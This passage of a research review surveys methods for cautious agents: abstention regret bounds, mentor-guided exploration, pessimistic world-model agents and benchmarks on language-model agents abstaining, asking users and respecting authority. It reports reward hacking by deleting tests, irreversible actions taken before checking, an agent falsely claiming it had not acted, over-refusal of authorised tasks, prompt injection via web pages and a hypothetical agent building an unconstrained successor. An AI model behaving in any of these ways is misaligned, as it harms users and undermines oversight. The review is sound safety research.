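$$\mathbb{E}[\text{Reg}(T)] \;\le\; c\left[(\ln T)^{n+1}\,(L+\sigma^2)\,T^{\,1-1/(n+2)} \;+\; T\,\Pr(\|x\| \ge \ln T)\right]$$

for long enough runs, where c doesn't depend on T and the last factor is the probability that an input lies at or beyond the boundary. The first term covers mistakes made while learning inside it. The second covers good opportunities missed outside, each worth at most 1. For any fixed distribution of inputs, both terms grow more slowly than T.

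The guarantee weakens quickly as n grows. With one number per input and a million rounds, there are about 2,800 cubes, so the agent can visit each one hundreds of times. With ten numbers, there are more than 6 × 10¹⁶ cubes, and the agent will almost never enter the same one twice. The exponent is then 11/12, and it approaches 1 as n increases. Liaw and Plaut suggest that the agent could share information between neighbouring cubes, or extend the boundary around cubes that turn out to be good, but they don't expect to remove the problem entirely.

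They also ran simulations in which each input was a single number, for up to 500,000 rounds. When very unfamiliar inputs were common and committing on them was harmful, a standard exploring algorithm had very high regret, while the cautious agent learned where to commit. When such inputs were rare, the standard algorithm did well, even though committing on them was just as harmful. The results match the theory, but they don't test its assumptions because the simulations used the same reward function as the first proof.

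Some of those assumptions are hard to meet. The agent must know L, the amount of noise and the number of rounds, and the inputs must be independent draws from one distribution, which rules out a winter that arrives gradually. Abstaining must also be safe in every situation, but a car that stops in the fast lane may cause a crash. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) replaces the option of doing nothing with a complete policy known to be safe. Before each action, the agent makes a pessimistic estimate of the total cost of taking that action and then following the safe policy. If the estimate exceeds a limit, the agent switches to the safe policy for the rest of the episode. This could work for the car in the fast lane if someone already has a policy that is safe in snow.

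### Why low regret doesn't guarantee safety

Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that no error in their model is absolutely irreparable. A loss of 1,000 is ruinous over 1,000 rounds but hardly changes the average over a billion. By this measure, a fatal crash becomes acceptable if the car drives for long enough.

*Consistent Model Chasing Is Minimax Optimal* (2026) makes the general point that, for controllers that must keep an unfamiliar system stable, regret can grow as slowly as anyone likes while the worst deviation has no limit. For example, a controller might disturb the system at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, each time by the square root of the step number. After a million steps, the disturbances add up to about 2,470, or 0.0025 per step, but the largest is 724 and the next will be 1,024. Conversely, the controller with the smallest possible worst deviation has regret that grows in proportion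 to time.

A guarantee about catastrophes therefore has to limit their total probability. A car with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a fatal crash on each journey has a low average risk, but its chance of completing 1,000 journeys without a fatal crash is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%.

### Asking a mentor

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) uses this stricter standard. In its model, $\mu_t(x,y)$ is the probability that action y avoids catastrophe on input x at step t, given that none has happened before. The agent's chance of getting through all T steps is the product of these probabilities. The agent never observes them, which is realistic, since a driver who gets home safely doesn't learn how close they came to crashing. Its only source of information is a mentor who, when asked, shows what they would do. Regret is the mentor's chance of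 avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's. The aim is for both total regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help to approach zero as T grows.

To learn anything from the mentor's answers, the agent must be able to apply them to similar situations. Plaut and colleagues call this assumption *local generalisation*:

$$\left|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))\right| \le L\,\|x-x'\|$$

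Here $\pi^m(x)$ is the mentor's action on input $x$. Copying what the mentor did on a similar input is almost as safe as doing what the mentor would do on the current one.

Even with this assumption, the agent must in general either keep asking or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. To prove this, Plaut and colleagues divide the inputs into many narrow sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky. Knowing which action is safe in one section doesn't help the agent in the next, so an agent that seldom asks has to guess in most sections.

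Some invented numbers show how the small risks add up. Suppose there are a million steps and 10,000 sections, L is 1, and the agent asks 1,000 times. At least 9,000 sections never receive an answer, and the agent guesses wrongly in about half of them. Each wrong action brings a risk of only 1 in 40,000 on average, but there are about 450,000 of them. The agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe is roughly

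$$e^{-450{,}000/40{,}000} \approx 0.000013$$

or 1 in 77,000, although the mentor would have avoided it with certainty.

### Mentors whose behaviour an agent can learn

The proof depends on a mentor whose behaviour has no pattern across sections. If the agent knows the mentor follows a policy from a sufficiently simple class, it can rule out policies as it receives answers. Learning theory has two standard measures of how simple a class is. The *VC dimension* is the size of the largest set of inputs for which every possible combination of answers matches some policy in the class. The *Littlestone dimension* is the number of mistakes an adversary who chooses the inputs can force on the best possible learner.

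Suppose the mentor brakes whenever the gap to the car in front is below a distance the agent doesn't know. The VC dimension of such rules is 1, because no such rule brakes at 30 metres without also braking at 20. Their Littlestone dimension is infinite, because an adversary can keep choosing gaps closer and closer to the unknown distance. Plaut and colleagues' guarantee holds if either the Littlestone dimension is finite, or the VC dimension is finite and the inputs aren't too concentrated in any small region. These rules meet the second condition as long as nobody picks the gaps to mislead the agent.

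Their algorithm for two actions works roughly like this:

1. Give each candidate policy a weight, and pick one at random in proportion to the weights.
2. Ask the mentor on a small random share of steps, and reduce the weights of the candidates that disagree with the answer.
3. On the other steps, look at the action that the picked policy proposes, and find the most similar earlier input on which the agent asked for help and the mentor chose that action.
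4. If even that input is too different from the current one, ask the mentor. Otherwise, take the proposed action.

The weights limit how often the agent departs from what the mentor would do, and the similarity check limits the danger of each departure, because the mentor has taken the same action in a similar situation. The agent needs both limits, since many small risks can add up to a near-certain catastrophe.

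The agent can only become about as safe as its mentor. Plaut and colleagues argue that if an application has no almost perfectly safe mentor, it may be better to avoid that application.

### Irreversible worlds

The 2024 result is only about avoiding catastrophe, which a car may do by staying parked. In the 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues extend it to an agent that must also earn reward, in an MDP with infinitely many states, irreversible actions and no resets. They prove that the agent's regret and the number of questions it asks both grow more slowly than T.

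The proof starts with any algorithm that learns well when it receives the right answer at every step and no mistake is catastrophic. It first adapts the algorithm to learn from occasional answers, then adds a rule to ask for help when no similar answer exists. The last step shows that an agent with total regret R in the avoiding-catastrophe problem has regret of at most (T + 1)R in the irreversible world.

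This last step is less obvious, because avoiding disaster doesn't usually ensure a high reward. It works because the avoiding-catastrophe guarantee holds for every way of assigning danger to actions that satisfies local generalisation, so "danger" can mean reaching states that the mentor would have been less likely to reach. An agent that avoids all such dangers tends to stay in situations like the mentor's, where it can earn about as much. If it drifts away, it loses at most 1 for each remaining step, which explains the factor of about T.

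The table shows what the upper limits imply for a million steps, ignoring constants and logarithms. The second column is for the agent that abstains, and the other two are for agents with a mentor.

| Numbers per input | Average regret per round when abstaining | Share of steps spent asking, 2024 | Share of steps spent asking, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 10% | 3% |
| 2 | 0.03 | 25% | 10% |
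| 10 | 0.32 | 72% | 53% |
| 784 | 0.98 | 99.6% | 99.1% |

The last row corresponds to one of the digit pictures from the image tests, which has 784 pixels. An agent that needed this many answers would do little more than pass pictures to the mentor. These are worst-case limits, and real pictures vary in far fewer ways than their pixel count suggests, but the theorems don't guarantee anything better. Plaut and colleagues expect that data collected before deployment could improve the limits considerably, since their agent starts with no knowledge and learns only by asking.

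Learning from an expert is much easier when mistakes have no lasting effects. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) describes an agent that pays for expert answers and learns to correct them. The agent's regret grows only slightly faster than the square root of T, but the proof assumes that losses are bounded and that actions don't change what happens later.

The mentor guarantees also require a reliable measure of similarity. In an example from Plaut and colleagues, a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray usually carries about the same cancer risk as a 3 mm spot, but if the risk jumped at 3 mm, a measure based on size alone would wrongly treat the two as alike. They argue that a better measure would put the two spots far apart, and that the agent only needs to find the distance to the nearest relevant example. But they concede that this amounts to having a perfect novelty detector, which nobody knows how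 to build.

The digit networks treated the letter O as a zero. An agent that measured similarity in the same way would find a nearby zero, copy the mentor's answer and never ask for help. The local generalisation assumption excludes this case, since it requires that what was right for the zero is nearly right for the O. The theorem is still correct, but it doesn't help with hazards that look familiar to the agent.

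### Planning for the worst plausible world

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, don't need a measure of similarity. Their agent considers a large set of *world-models*, each a program that predicts observations and rewards from everything that has happened so far. It gives each model a probability and updates these probabilities with Bayes' rule. Starting with the most probable model, it then adds others until together they hold more than a share β of the total probability. Its policy is the one with the best worst case among those models:

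$$\pi^\beta = \arg\max_\pi \; \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}^\beta} V^\pi_\nu$$

$V^\pi_\nu$ is the value of policy π in world-model ν, and $\mathcal{M}^\beta$ is the set of models the agent keeps. A β closer to 1 adds less probable models to the set and makes the agent more pessimistic. This agent resembles the 1-of-N agent, which plans for the worst of N sampled reward models, but here the models also cover how the world responds.

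A pessimistic agent doesn't explore, so it needs a mentor to show it better options. At each step, the agent samples one world-model and one guess about the mentor's policy, and calculates how well the mentor would do in that world. It lets the mentor choose the action if this value exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if the agent's worst-case value is zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that its chance of asking approaches zero.

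The main safety result concerns any event E that has never happened, such as a particular kind of accident. Suppose μ is the true world. Among the agent's models is a version of μ that is identical until E happens and then pays zero forever. As long as E hasn't happened, both models predict the same observations, so no evidence can make this version less probable relative to the truth. If β is high enough, the agent keeps it in mind. Causing E then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent picks something else or defers to the mentor. The probability that the agent is never the first to cause E is at least

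$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w(\mu)}$$

where w(μ) is the probability the agent initially gives to the true world, and $c_E$ is the initial probability of the doomed version divided by w(μ).

Nobody has to describe E or recognise it when it happens, which addresses the main complaint about written rules. But the agent may need to be extremely pessimistic. Suppose w(μ) is 1% and the doomed version is a thousandth as probable as the true world. To keep the chance of failure below 1%, 1 − β must be below 0.01 × 0.001 × 0.01, or one in ten million. Cohen and Hutter point out that if the mentor chose every action for a period, the agent would become more confident in the true world, making this requirement easier to meet.

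The theorem covers only the action that completes the event, so the agent could still create a situation in which the mentor's next ordinary action causes the event. Extreme pessimism also doesn't turn the agent into a copy of its mentor. If the mentor picks heads or tails by tossing a fair coin, and heads gives twice the reward, the agent learns to pick heads more than half the time, however pessimistic it is.

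### An imagined loss

In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) get a similar effect by changing which rewards the agent thinks are possible. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes it might also receive −L, where L is large. After a long run of good rewards, it has little to gain from changing its behaviour and much to lose.

Suppose the agent thinks there is a probability p that the reward will be −L from now on. Since it can earn at most 1 per step otherwise, the value it predicts is no higher than

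$$(1-p)\cdot 1 + p\cdot(-L) = 1-(L+1)\,p$$

A mentor takes over whenever this predicted value falls to −1 or below. No true reward is negative, so only the imagined loss can push the value that low. With L = 999, a 0.2% probability of that loss is enough.

The agent becomes this suspicious when something new happens because its beliefs cover every computable world, with more weight on those that a shorter program can describe. One such world behaves exactly like the real one until E happens and then pays −L forever. If a program of K(E) bits can recognise E, this world has a weight of at least about $2^{-K(E)}$ relative to the true one. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if

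$$L \ge 2^{K(E)+C}$$

for some constant C, the agent never causes E before a mentor does. The suspicion fades with repetition. Once E has happened often enough, the agent may cause it too.

Each extra bit in the description of E doubles the L that the theorem requires. For 100 bits, about twelve typed characters, L must be at least 10³⁰. A program that recognises a skid from camera images would be far longer. The upper limit on how often the safety rule calls a mentor also grows in proportion to L. So the guarantee covers only events with very short descriptions, unless L is so large that the limit on calls is too high to be useful in practice.

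The agent also calls on a mentor at random times to discover better strategies. At step t, it does so with probability $t^{-1/3}$, and the mentor stays in charge for ln t / (6(1 − γ)) steps. These periods become rarer very slowly. With γ = 0.99, the mentor would be in charge about 70% of the time around step one million and about 4% around step one trillion. Ebtekar and Cohen chose this schedule to prove that the agent's regret against its best mentor grows only slightly faster than $T^{2/3}$, whereas Cohen and Hutter give no rate. A practical system might use a different schedule.

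Both pairs of researchers measure performance from wherever the agent currently is. An agent that had already entered Hell could therefore satisfy the performance guarantee, and only the separate safety theorems make entering Hell unlikely. Those theorems require mentors who avoid the catastrophe themselves, including when they take over partway through something the agent started.

The agents' aversion to novelty also applies to welcome events. If a cure for a disease would be unprecedented and the mentors can't produce it, the Golden Handcuffs agent can't either. Ebtekar and Cohen add that the agent might build a successor without the handcuffs, and that a mentor who took over the original agent might be unable to stop the successor.

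Neither agent is practical to build. Cohen and Hutter's agent would have to update its beliefs about an enormous set of programs and search for the best policy against the worst of them, which is feasible only when the set is very simple. The Golden Handcuffs agent is not computable, because its beliefs cover every program, including those that never finish running. Ebtekar and Cohen hope that neural networks can approximate such beliefs, but an approximation might leave out the doomed world that the proof relies on, and then the agent would have no reason to be careful.

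### What each guarantee assumes

| Agent | Safe default | Mentor | Smoothness | Tractability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liaw and Plaut | Abstaining always earns 0 | No | Reward for committing changes gradually | Practical with few numbers per input |
| Plaut and colleagues, 2024 | No | Yes | Mentor's actions remain nearly as safe in similar situations | Slow, because it tracks many candidate policies |
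| Plaut and colleagues, 2025 | No | Yes | Mentor's actions have nearly the same effects in similar situations | Slow, for the same reason |
| Cohen and Hutter | No | Yes | No | Only for very simple sets of models |
| Ebtekar and Cohen | No | One or more | No | Not computable |
| k-of-N agent of Mohammedalamen and colleagues | No | No | None stated | Practical in small tasks |

The k-of-N agent's guarantee seems to require the fewest assumptions, but only because it covers the ensemble's predictions, not the true rewards. It still assumes bounded rewards and known transitions. In a Heaven or Hell problem, the ensemble would have no data on either action and could predict a higher reward for Hell.

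The help action in the image tests is much like abstaining in Liaw and Plaut's work. Their agent is told from the start that abstaining is safe, but the k-of-N agent has to infer the value of help from its training rewards, and no theorem guarantees that this value will hold in a new situation.

To prove something about the true rewards, Mohammedalamen and colleagues would have to assume a link between those rewards and the ensemble's predictions. They could assume, for example, that at least a certain share of the networks predict a very low reward for any catastrophic action, so that random draws from the ensemble often include one of these low predictions. Like smoothness or a mentor, this assumption would give the agent evidence of danger before it acts. It would fail for any hazard that all the networks mistake for something familiar, as they did the letter O.

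## Caution in deployed language-model agents

A *language-model agent* is a language model connected to tools, so that it can edit files, run programs and send messages as well as write text. The software around the model, its *harness*, passes information to the model and carries out the actions it chooses. *AI Agent Safety is a Reinforcement Learning Problem* (McLean, Lee and colleagues, 2026) argues that when deployed agents cause harm, their failures are instances of problems that reinforcement-learning researchers have studied for decades. Mohammedalamen, the first author of *Learning to Be Cautious*, also contributed to this paper.

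A language-model agent pursues a long-term objective, receives observations and feedback, and takes actions whose consequences may appear only later. Reinforcement learning was built for this kind of problem, so McLean and colleagues expect its tools to help diagnose and fix these agents' failures.

### How well the comparison fits

Some of the old problems are easy to recognise. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) repeats the list from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which includes reward hacking (exploiting a loophole in the reward instead of doing the task) and side effects. A coding agent that deletes a failing test so that its program passes is hacking its reward. If it overwrites a colleague's file along the way, that is a side effect. The terms needed for learned caution are harder to match:

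| | Car in snow | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Points for distance, penalties for collisions | In training, a score from tests, people or another model; in use, often nothing |
| Novelty | A road surface absent from training | A changed tool, an outdated note in memory, an unusually long task |
| Help action | Hand control to a human driver | Ask the user |

A coding agent's training score is usually a proxy for what people want. The k-of-N method treats training rewards as correct, so it doesn't help if that score rewards deleting tests. More training may not help either. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, the models started out competent enough to settle on a locally rewarding strategy before they discovered the safe one, and reinforcement learning did not correct this.

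The examples of novelty in the table come from *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), which adds that agents change their own environment as they act. But an agent can also go wrong in a familiar situation. "Delete the old reports" is an ordinary request, yet the agent may not know which reports the user means. The members of an ensemble trained on thousands of similar requests might all make the same wrong guess. This is still epistemic uncertainty, but it concerns one user's wishes, so asking the user one question may resolve it when more training examples would not.

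Asking a user gives the agent an answer, which the help action in the image tests did not, so it is closer to consulting a mentor. It also takes the user's time, which varies and which nobody includes in the reward when the agent asks.

### When "I don't know" pays

Whether a model learns to say "I don't know" depends heavily on how its training scores that answer. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one loses c, and "I don't know" earns u. A model that has probability p of being right should answer only if

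$$p - c(1-p) > u, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{u+c}{1+c}$$

If c and u are both zero, any chance of being right makes guessing worthwhile. With c = 3 and u = 0, the model should answer only when it is at least 75% sure.

Search-R1, a model trained to answer questions with a search engine, shows the effect of the first scheme. Its training rewarded exact matches with the right answer and gave no reward for answering "unknown". *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) reports that the model abstained on under 1% of questions with no answer in the search results. Rewards can also make models too cautious. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), lopsided rewards led models to refuse harmless or ambiguous inputs.

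*Search Engines Never Say No* also tested a search tool that returns a refusal and the reason for it instead of irrelevant passages. Three agents (two sizes of Qwen3, and Claude Haiku 4.5) then abstained on 83.7% of the unanswerable questions on average, up from 24.4%, and their wrong answers fell from 64.5% to 10.5%. The refusals had little effect on two stronger models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, whose abstention rate rose from 1.4% to 3.2%. A written instruction worked better for them, raising the rate to 17.3%. A warning that makes one model cautious may therefore have almost no effect on a more capable one.

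Developers can train models directly to abstain. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a model to give "I don't know" as its final answer. It evaluates the model on AbstentionBench, a 2025 benchmark by Kirichenko and colleagues that covers six reasons a question may have no good answer, including a false premise, missing context and facts that have changed since training. The benchmark also includes answerable questions, so a model can't score well by always abstaining. According to *PhantomBench* (2026), AbstentionBench showed that fine-tuning models to reason made them worse at abstaining.

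### Asking the user

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, removed or obscured three to five pieces of information in each of 300 programming and database tasks. For example, one task is to count the "quick pit stops" in a set of races, but nothing defines "quick". The agent could ask a simulated human, which supplied the missing fact only if the question was relevant. The table shows how often each model succeeded in at least one of three attempts.

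| Model | Database, full information | Database, must ask | Programming, full information | Programming, must ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |

The drop is very large, but part of it comes from the scoring, because an agent has to fill every gap to pass. Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps in the database tasks. An agent with an independent 61% chance of finding each of four gaps would find all four in only 14% of attempts. The share of gaps found, which ranged from 14% to 61% across the models, is a fairer measure of how well they recognise missing information.

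Most gaps become visible only after work begins. When Trinh and colleagues gave Claude the task description but no access to the database, it found 11% of the gaps. This is a problem for any system that checks a request for ambiguity only at the start.

An agent that notices a gap doesn't always ask about it. In 45% of the cases where Claude's work didn't match what the user wanted, Claude acknowledged in its written reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway. The GPT models more often acted confidently on wrong beliefs, so they seldom considered asking a question.

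Trinh and colleagues then trained a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, to ask better questions. Each relevant question earned 0.3, and each irrelevant or repeated one lost 0.1. If q is the chance that a question is relevant, asking pays on average when

$$0.3q - 0.1(1-q) > 0$$

which means q above 25%. A final reward for the share of gaps found lowers this threshold further. In a task with four gaps, finding one more adds 0.25, so a question is worth asking at anything above about 15%. Training improved both the questions and the success rate, and a model trained only on database tasks also asked better questions in programming tasks. That is encouraging after Slutzky and colleagues' evidence that safe behaviour transfers poorly, but each test used only 30 new tasks, and real users are less consistent than the simulated one. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026)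 takes a related approach, in which the agent asks only when it expects the answer to reduce its uncertainty about the user's goal and improve its next actions.

Users also leave out restrictions, and agents are less likely to notice these omissions. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) rewrote 48 tasks to make the goal, context or constraints ambiguous or missing, then ran five models in four harnesses. Unclear goals cut the completion rate by 57.2 percentage points. Unclear constraints cut it by only 2.1 points, but the share of runs that respected the constraints fell by 73 points.

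Part of that fall was unavoidable, because Huang and colleagues counted violations of restrictions that the agent had never been told about. A cautious agent could still have asked before opening a protected file. To estimate how much the agents' existing questions could help, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of each run in which the agent asked something with the same system's average result under full instructions:

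$$J^{\text{clar}} = (1-C)\,J + C\,F$$

C is 1 if the agent asked, J is 1 if the original run succeeded, and both are 0 otherwise. F is the success rate with full instructions. An agent that asks in 10% of runs can therefore gain at most 10 points. The estimate suggested that answering the agent's questions would let it finish some incomplete work but would not prevent most violations. An agent stops and asks when a goal is missing, but it can keep working when a restriction is missing.

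### Checking before an irreversible step

An agent can often be cautious without refusing or asking, by doing the reversible part of a task first. Suppose a user wants to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next one. A careful agent checks that the seat is available before cancelling. In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that models often cancelled first, then discovered and reported that there was no such seat, leaving the simulated traveller with no flight.

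One benchmark has 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should act in one version of each task, but a single change in the other version means it should refuse or ask. An agent that ignores the change and acts with probability a gets both versions right with probability a(1 − a), which is never more than 25%. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both right in 59.5% of pairs. On average, the models handled 80.6% of the "act" versions correctly but only 59.1% of the "refuse or ask" versions.

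Conflicting evidence was the hardest category, where agents got 28% of pairs correct on average, and missing tools were the easiest, at 67%. This is probably because an agent can't proceed without a necessary tool but can easily overlook a registry that contradicts a file. When the problem appeared only during the work, 74% of the agents' failures came after a tool had already shown the problem.

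The models were no more careful when their actions had lasting effects. They abstained correctly in 58.5% of tasks with such effects, compared with 61.8% of tasks that involved only providing information. A reinforcement learner that estimated consequences well would treat these two kinds of task very differently.

Stopping without an explanation also counted as a failure, and it happened in 17.8% of the runs where the agent should have abstained. In another 2.6%, the agent took the action and then claimed it hadn't. That is the worst outcome for users because they have no reason to check for damage.

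*Learning When to Act or Refuse* (Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues, 2026) describes MOSAIC, a training method that rewards an agent for stopping early. Before acting, the agent can write out a safety check of matters such as permissions and whether the action is reversible. It can then use a tool, ask for clarification, or end the task with a stated reason. The agent attempts each training task four times, and another language model compares every pair of attempts and picks the safer and more appropriate one. An attempt earns one point for each comparison it wins and half a point for each tie, for a maximum of 3.

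The comparisons matter because two attempts can end the same way even when one was more cautious. One agent may immediately reject a malicious instruction hidden in a web page, while another follows it as far as the login screen and then gives up. The two attempts might get the same score if rated separately, but a side-by-side comparison should favour the first.

The effects depended on how each model behaved before training. Qwen2.5-7B refused 87% of harmful tasks, up from 74%, and its harm score halved. Phi-4 had been refusing too much. It went from refusing 43% of harmless tasks to 19%, but it also refused fewer harmful ones, 88% instead of 94%, and hidden malicious instructions succeeded more often. The training seems to have moved both models towards a similar level of caution, which made Qwen2.5-7B safer and Phi-4 slightly less safe.

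### Refusing authorised work

Developers usually train refusal by rewarding a model for declining harmful requests, which may teach the model to react to how dangerous a request sounds. To separate how risky a task looks from whether it is permitted, Yang, Mi and colleagues (2026) built families of four related tasks in *AgentBoundary*. Each family includes one task that looks risky but that the user has authorised, and one that looks routine but requires a forbidden action.

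| Model | Completes risky-looking authorised tasks | Acts safely on routine-looking unauthorised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 28.7% | 99.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40.4% | 99.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 58.7% | 99.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.1% | 97.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B Uncensored | 90.2% | 66.4% |

The last two rows compare a model with a version altered to refuse less. The altered version completed far more of the authorised work but was much less safe, so reducing refusals in general doesn't teach a model which actions are allowed. Kimi K3 was as safe as GPT-5.5 and completed twice as many authorised tasks, which shows that a model can do more authorised work without being less safe.

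GPT-5.5 looks extremely cautious here, but in AgentAbstain it failed to abstain properly in about 40% of the cases where it had handled the matching "act" version correctly. The two results are compatible if its caution is mainly a response to signs of danger, because a missing detail or a contradictory date doesn't look dangerous. A single score for "caution" would hide this difference.

Yang and colleagues also trained a small module that revises the agent's reasoning just before each action, using what the agent has learned during the task. On average across ten systems, it raised completion of the risky-looking authorised tasks by 18.2 percentage points and safe behaviour on the unauthorised ones by 5.4 points. Evidence about whether an action is permitted often appears only while the agent is working, which may explain why revising the reasoning at that point improved both.

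### Penalising unfamiliar answers

Unlike the k-of-N agent, none of these training methods estimates uncertainty about reward. *Best-of-N* selection is technically closer to that agent. A language model writes N answers to a question, a reward model scores them, and the program returns the highest-scoring one. Increasing N makes it more likely that the answers include a good one, but also that they include a bad one the reward model overrates, so accuracy can fall beyond some point.

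Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, reduce this problem by penalising unfamiliar answers:

1. Take the numbers that the reward model computes internally for an answer, at a chosen layer. These are its features, and they stay fixed.
2. Train a small network to predict those features on the language model's ordinary answers to practice questions. Nobody has to mark the answers as right or wrong.
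3. For each new answer, measure how badly the small network predicts the features. A large error suggests that the answer is unlike those in its training.
4. Subtract a multiple of the error from the reward score and return the answer with the highest result.

If T(x, y) stands for the reward model's features for answer y to question x, P(x, y) for the small network's prediction, and $\hat r(x,y)$ for the reward score, the adjusted score is

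$$\hat r(x,y) - \lambda\,\|P(x,y) - T(x,y)\|^2$$

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The method reverses an older idea called *curiosity*, in which an exploring agent earns extra reward where its predictions are poor.

Yu and colleagues tested it with a three-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2. They trained the small network only on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but also tested it on harder mathematics (MATH-500) and varied reasoning tasks (BigBench-Hard). Each cell shows the best accuracy at any N, followed by the accuracy at N = 512.

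| Answer chosen by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward score | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Familiarity only | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |
| Both | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

On school mathematics, the combined score nearly removed the decline at large N. The main text describes accuracy as rising steadily with N, but the table shows a drop of 1.5 points from the peak. In one example, a long, incorrect answer ranked first out of 1,000 by reward and 996th after the penalty.

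On GSM8K, giving 80% of the weight to familiarity produced the best final accuracy. On the other two sets, ignoring the reward score worked best. On BigBench-Hard, the reward score was so misleading at N = 512 that the answer it ranked highest was correct less than 2% of the time. A penalty of fixed strength can't fully correct a score that bad, and a developer facing new questions wouldn't know in advance how much weight to give the reward score and familiarity.

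The choice of features mattered too. When Yu and colleagues had the predictor match the features of a randomly initialised network instead, final accuracy on GSM8K never exceeded 74.9%. Making the predictor more accurate tended to worsen results, because it predicted unfamiliar answers well and stopped flagging them. Yu and colleagues prove that the penalty improves on ordinary best-of-N in a simplified setting with linear rewards, under fairly strong assumptions.

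This approach needs only one extra network instead of a large ensemble. But it measures whether an answer is unusual, not whether its reward is uncertain, so it may rank a correct proof below a wrong one because the correct proof is less conventional. Like reward predictors that share one language model, the method also can't detect a difference that the shared features leave out. The program always returns one of the N answers, however unfamiliar they all are. A developer could add a rule to abstain or ask when even the best adjusted score is low, but Yu and colleagues didn't test one.

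Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, applies a similar idea during training. The agent gives less weight to rewards when its value estimates disagree or when annotators disagree about the reward. This cut reward hacking by up to 93.6% in grid worlds and simulated control tasks with simulated annotators, not in language models. The method also assumes that large reward errors come with visible disagreement, which is false when every model makes the same error.

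### Whether refusal is a category error

Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, reject the idea that developers can make agents safe by training them to refuse. They call it a category error. When a chatbot writes instructions for a weapon, the harm is in the text, so withholding the text prevents it. When an agent deletes a user account, the command looks the same whether or not the user had permission to order the deletion. The harm depends on whether

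$$\text{auth}(a) \subseteq A$$

where auth(a) is the authority that action a uses and A is the authority the user granted. Li and Zhao argue that since A isn't in the text, training on text can only teach a model to recognise suspicious wording.

In one study, models trained to resist malicious instructions failed at the first step of 47% to 77% of harmless tasks, compared with 3% for the original model, yet were easier to exploit when an attack lacked the usual warning signs. In another, models without such training regularly chose tools with more power than the task needed. Broad tools are easier to use because, unlike many narrow ones, they don't require the agent to name a folder or account. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) report that each of five models, when given tools, made unsafe tool calls for 10% to 52% of the harmful requests it refused in chat.

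Li and Zhao propose enforcing safety outside the model. Under *least privilege*, an old principle of computer security, a program gets only the permissions its task requires. A separate checker compares each proposed action with those permissions, then allows it, narrows it or passes it to a person.

An agent can't tell from the command alone whether an action is permitted, so the objection is strong against refusal based on wording. It doesn't follow that models can't learn to respect authority, because an agent also reads the user's instructions, access rules and error messages. Yang and colleagues' results suggest that agents can use such evidence. Where the evidence is missing, an agent can be cautious by asking, rather than refusing or complying, and Trinh and colleagues showed that training can improve this skill.

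An external checker also needs someone to specify A. That is easy for "read this folder" but hard for "sort out my inbox", which may or may not include deleting old newsletters. Li and Zhao say it is an open problem how much authority a system can infer and how much the user must declare. Nobody can write down every permission in advance, which is again the argument for learned caution. A checker can enforce stated limits, and an agent that recognises doubtful cases can ask about the rest. AM-Bench suggests that agents don't yet do this reliably, so for now the checker deserves more trust where the permissions are clear.

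### Written rules and judgement in practice

AI developers already combine rules with judgement. Anthropic (2026) trains its Claude models using *Claude's Constitution*, which generally favours good judgement over strict rules because rules can't anticipate every situation and can lead to bad results when followed rigidly. It still sets a few absolute limits, such as never helping to create weapons capable of mass casualties. These limits restrict Claude's own actions but don't require it to stop others from doing the same things, so Claude can always satisfy all of them by refusing. Refusal is therefore a safe default like the one in Liaw and Plaut's theory, but only with respect to these limits. In other cases, the constitution treats unnecessary refusal as a real drawback.

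Its advice for long tasks resembles the forms of caution in the benchmarks. Claude should look for ways to ask people questions without stopping all work, make its choices clear and reversible, and take special care before destructive actions, when pausing for confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay.

Microsoft's draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* puts more weight on a fixed order of priorities, ranking human control above capability, autonomy and finishing the task (THE Journal, 2026, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*). Under the draft, a model must accept shutdown and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. When Microsoft published the draft in September 2026, it had not yet used it in training and intended a revised version to guide development from 2027.

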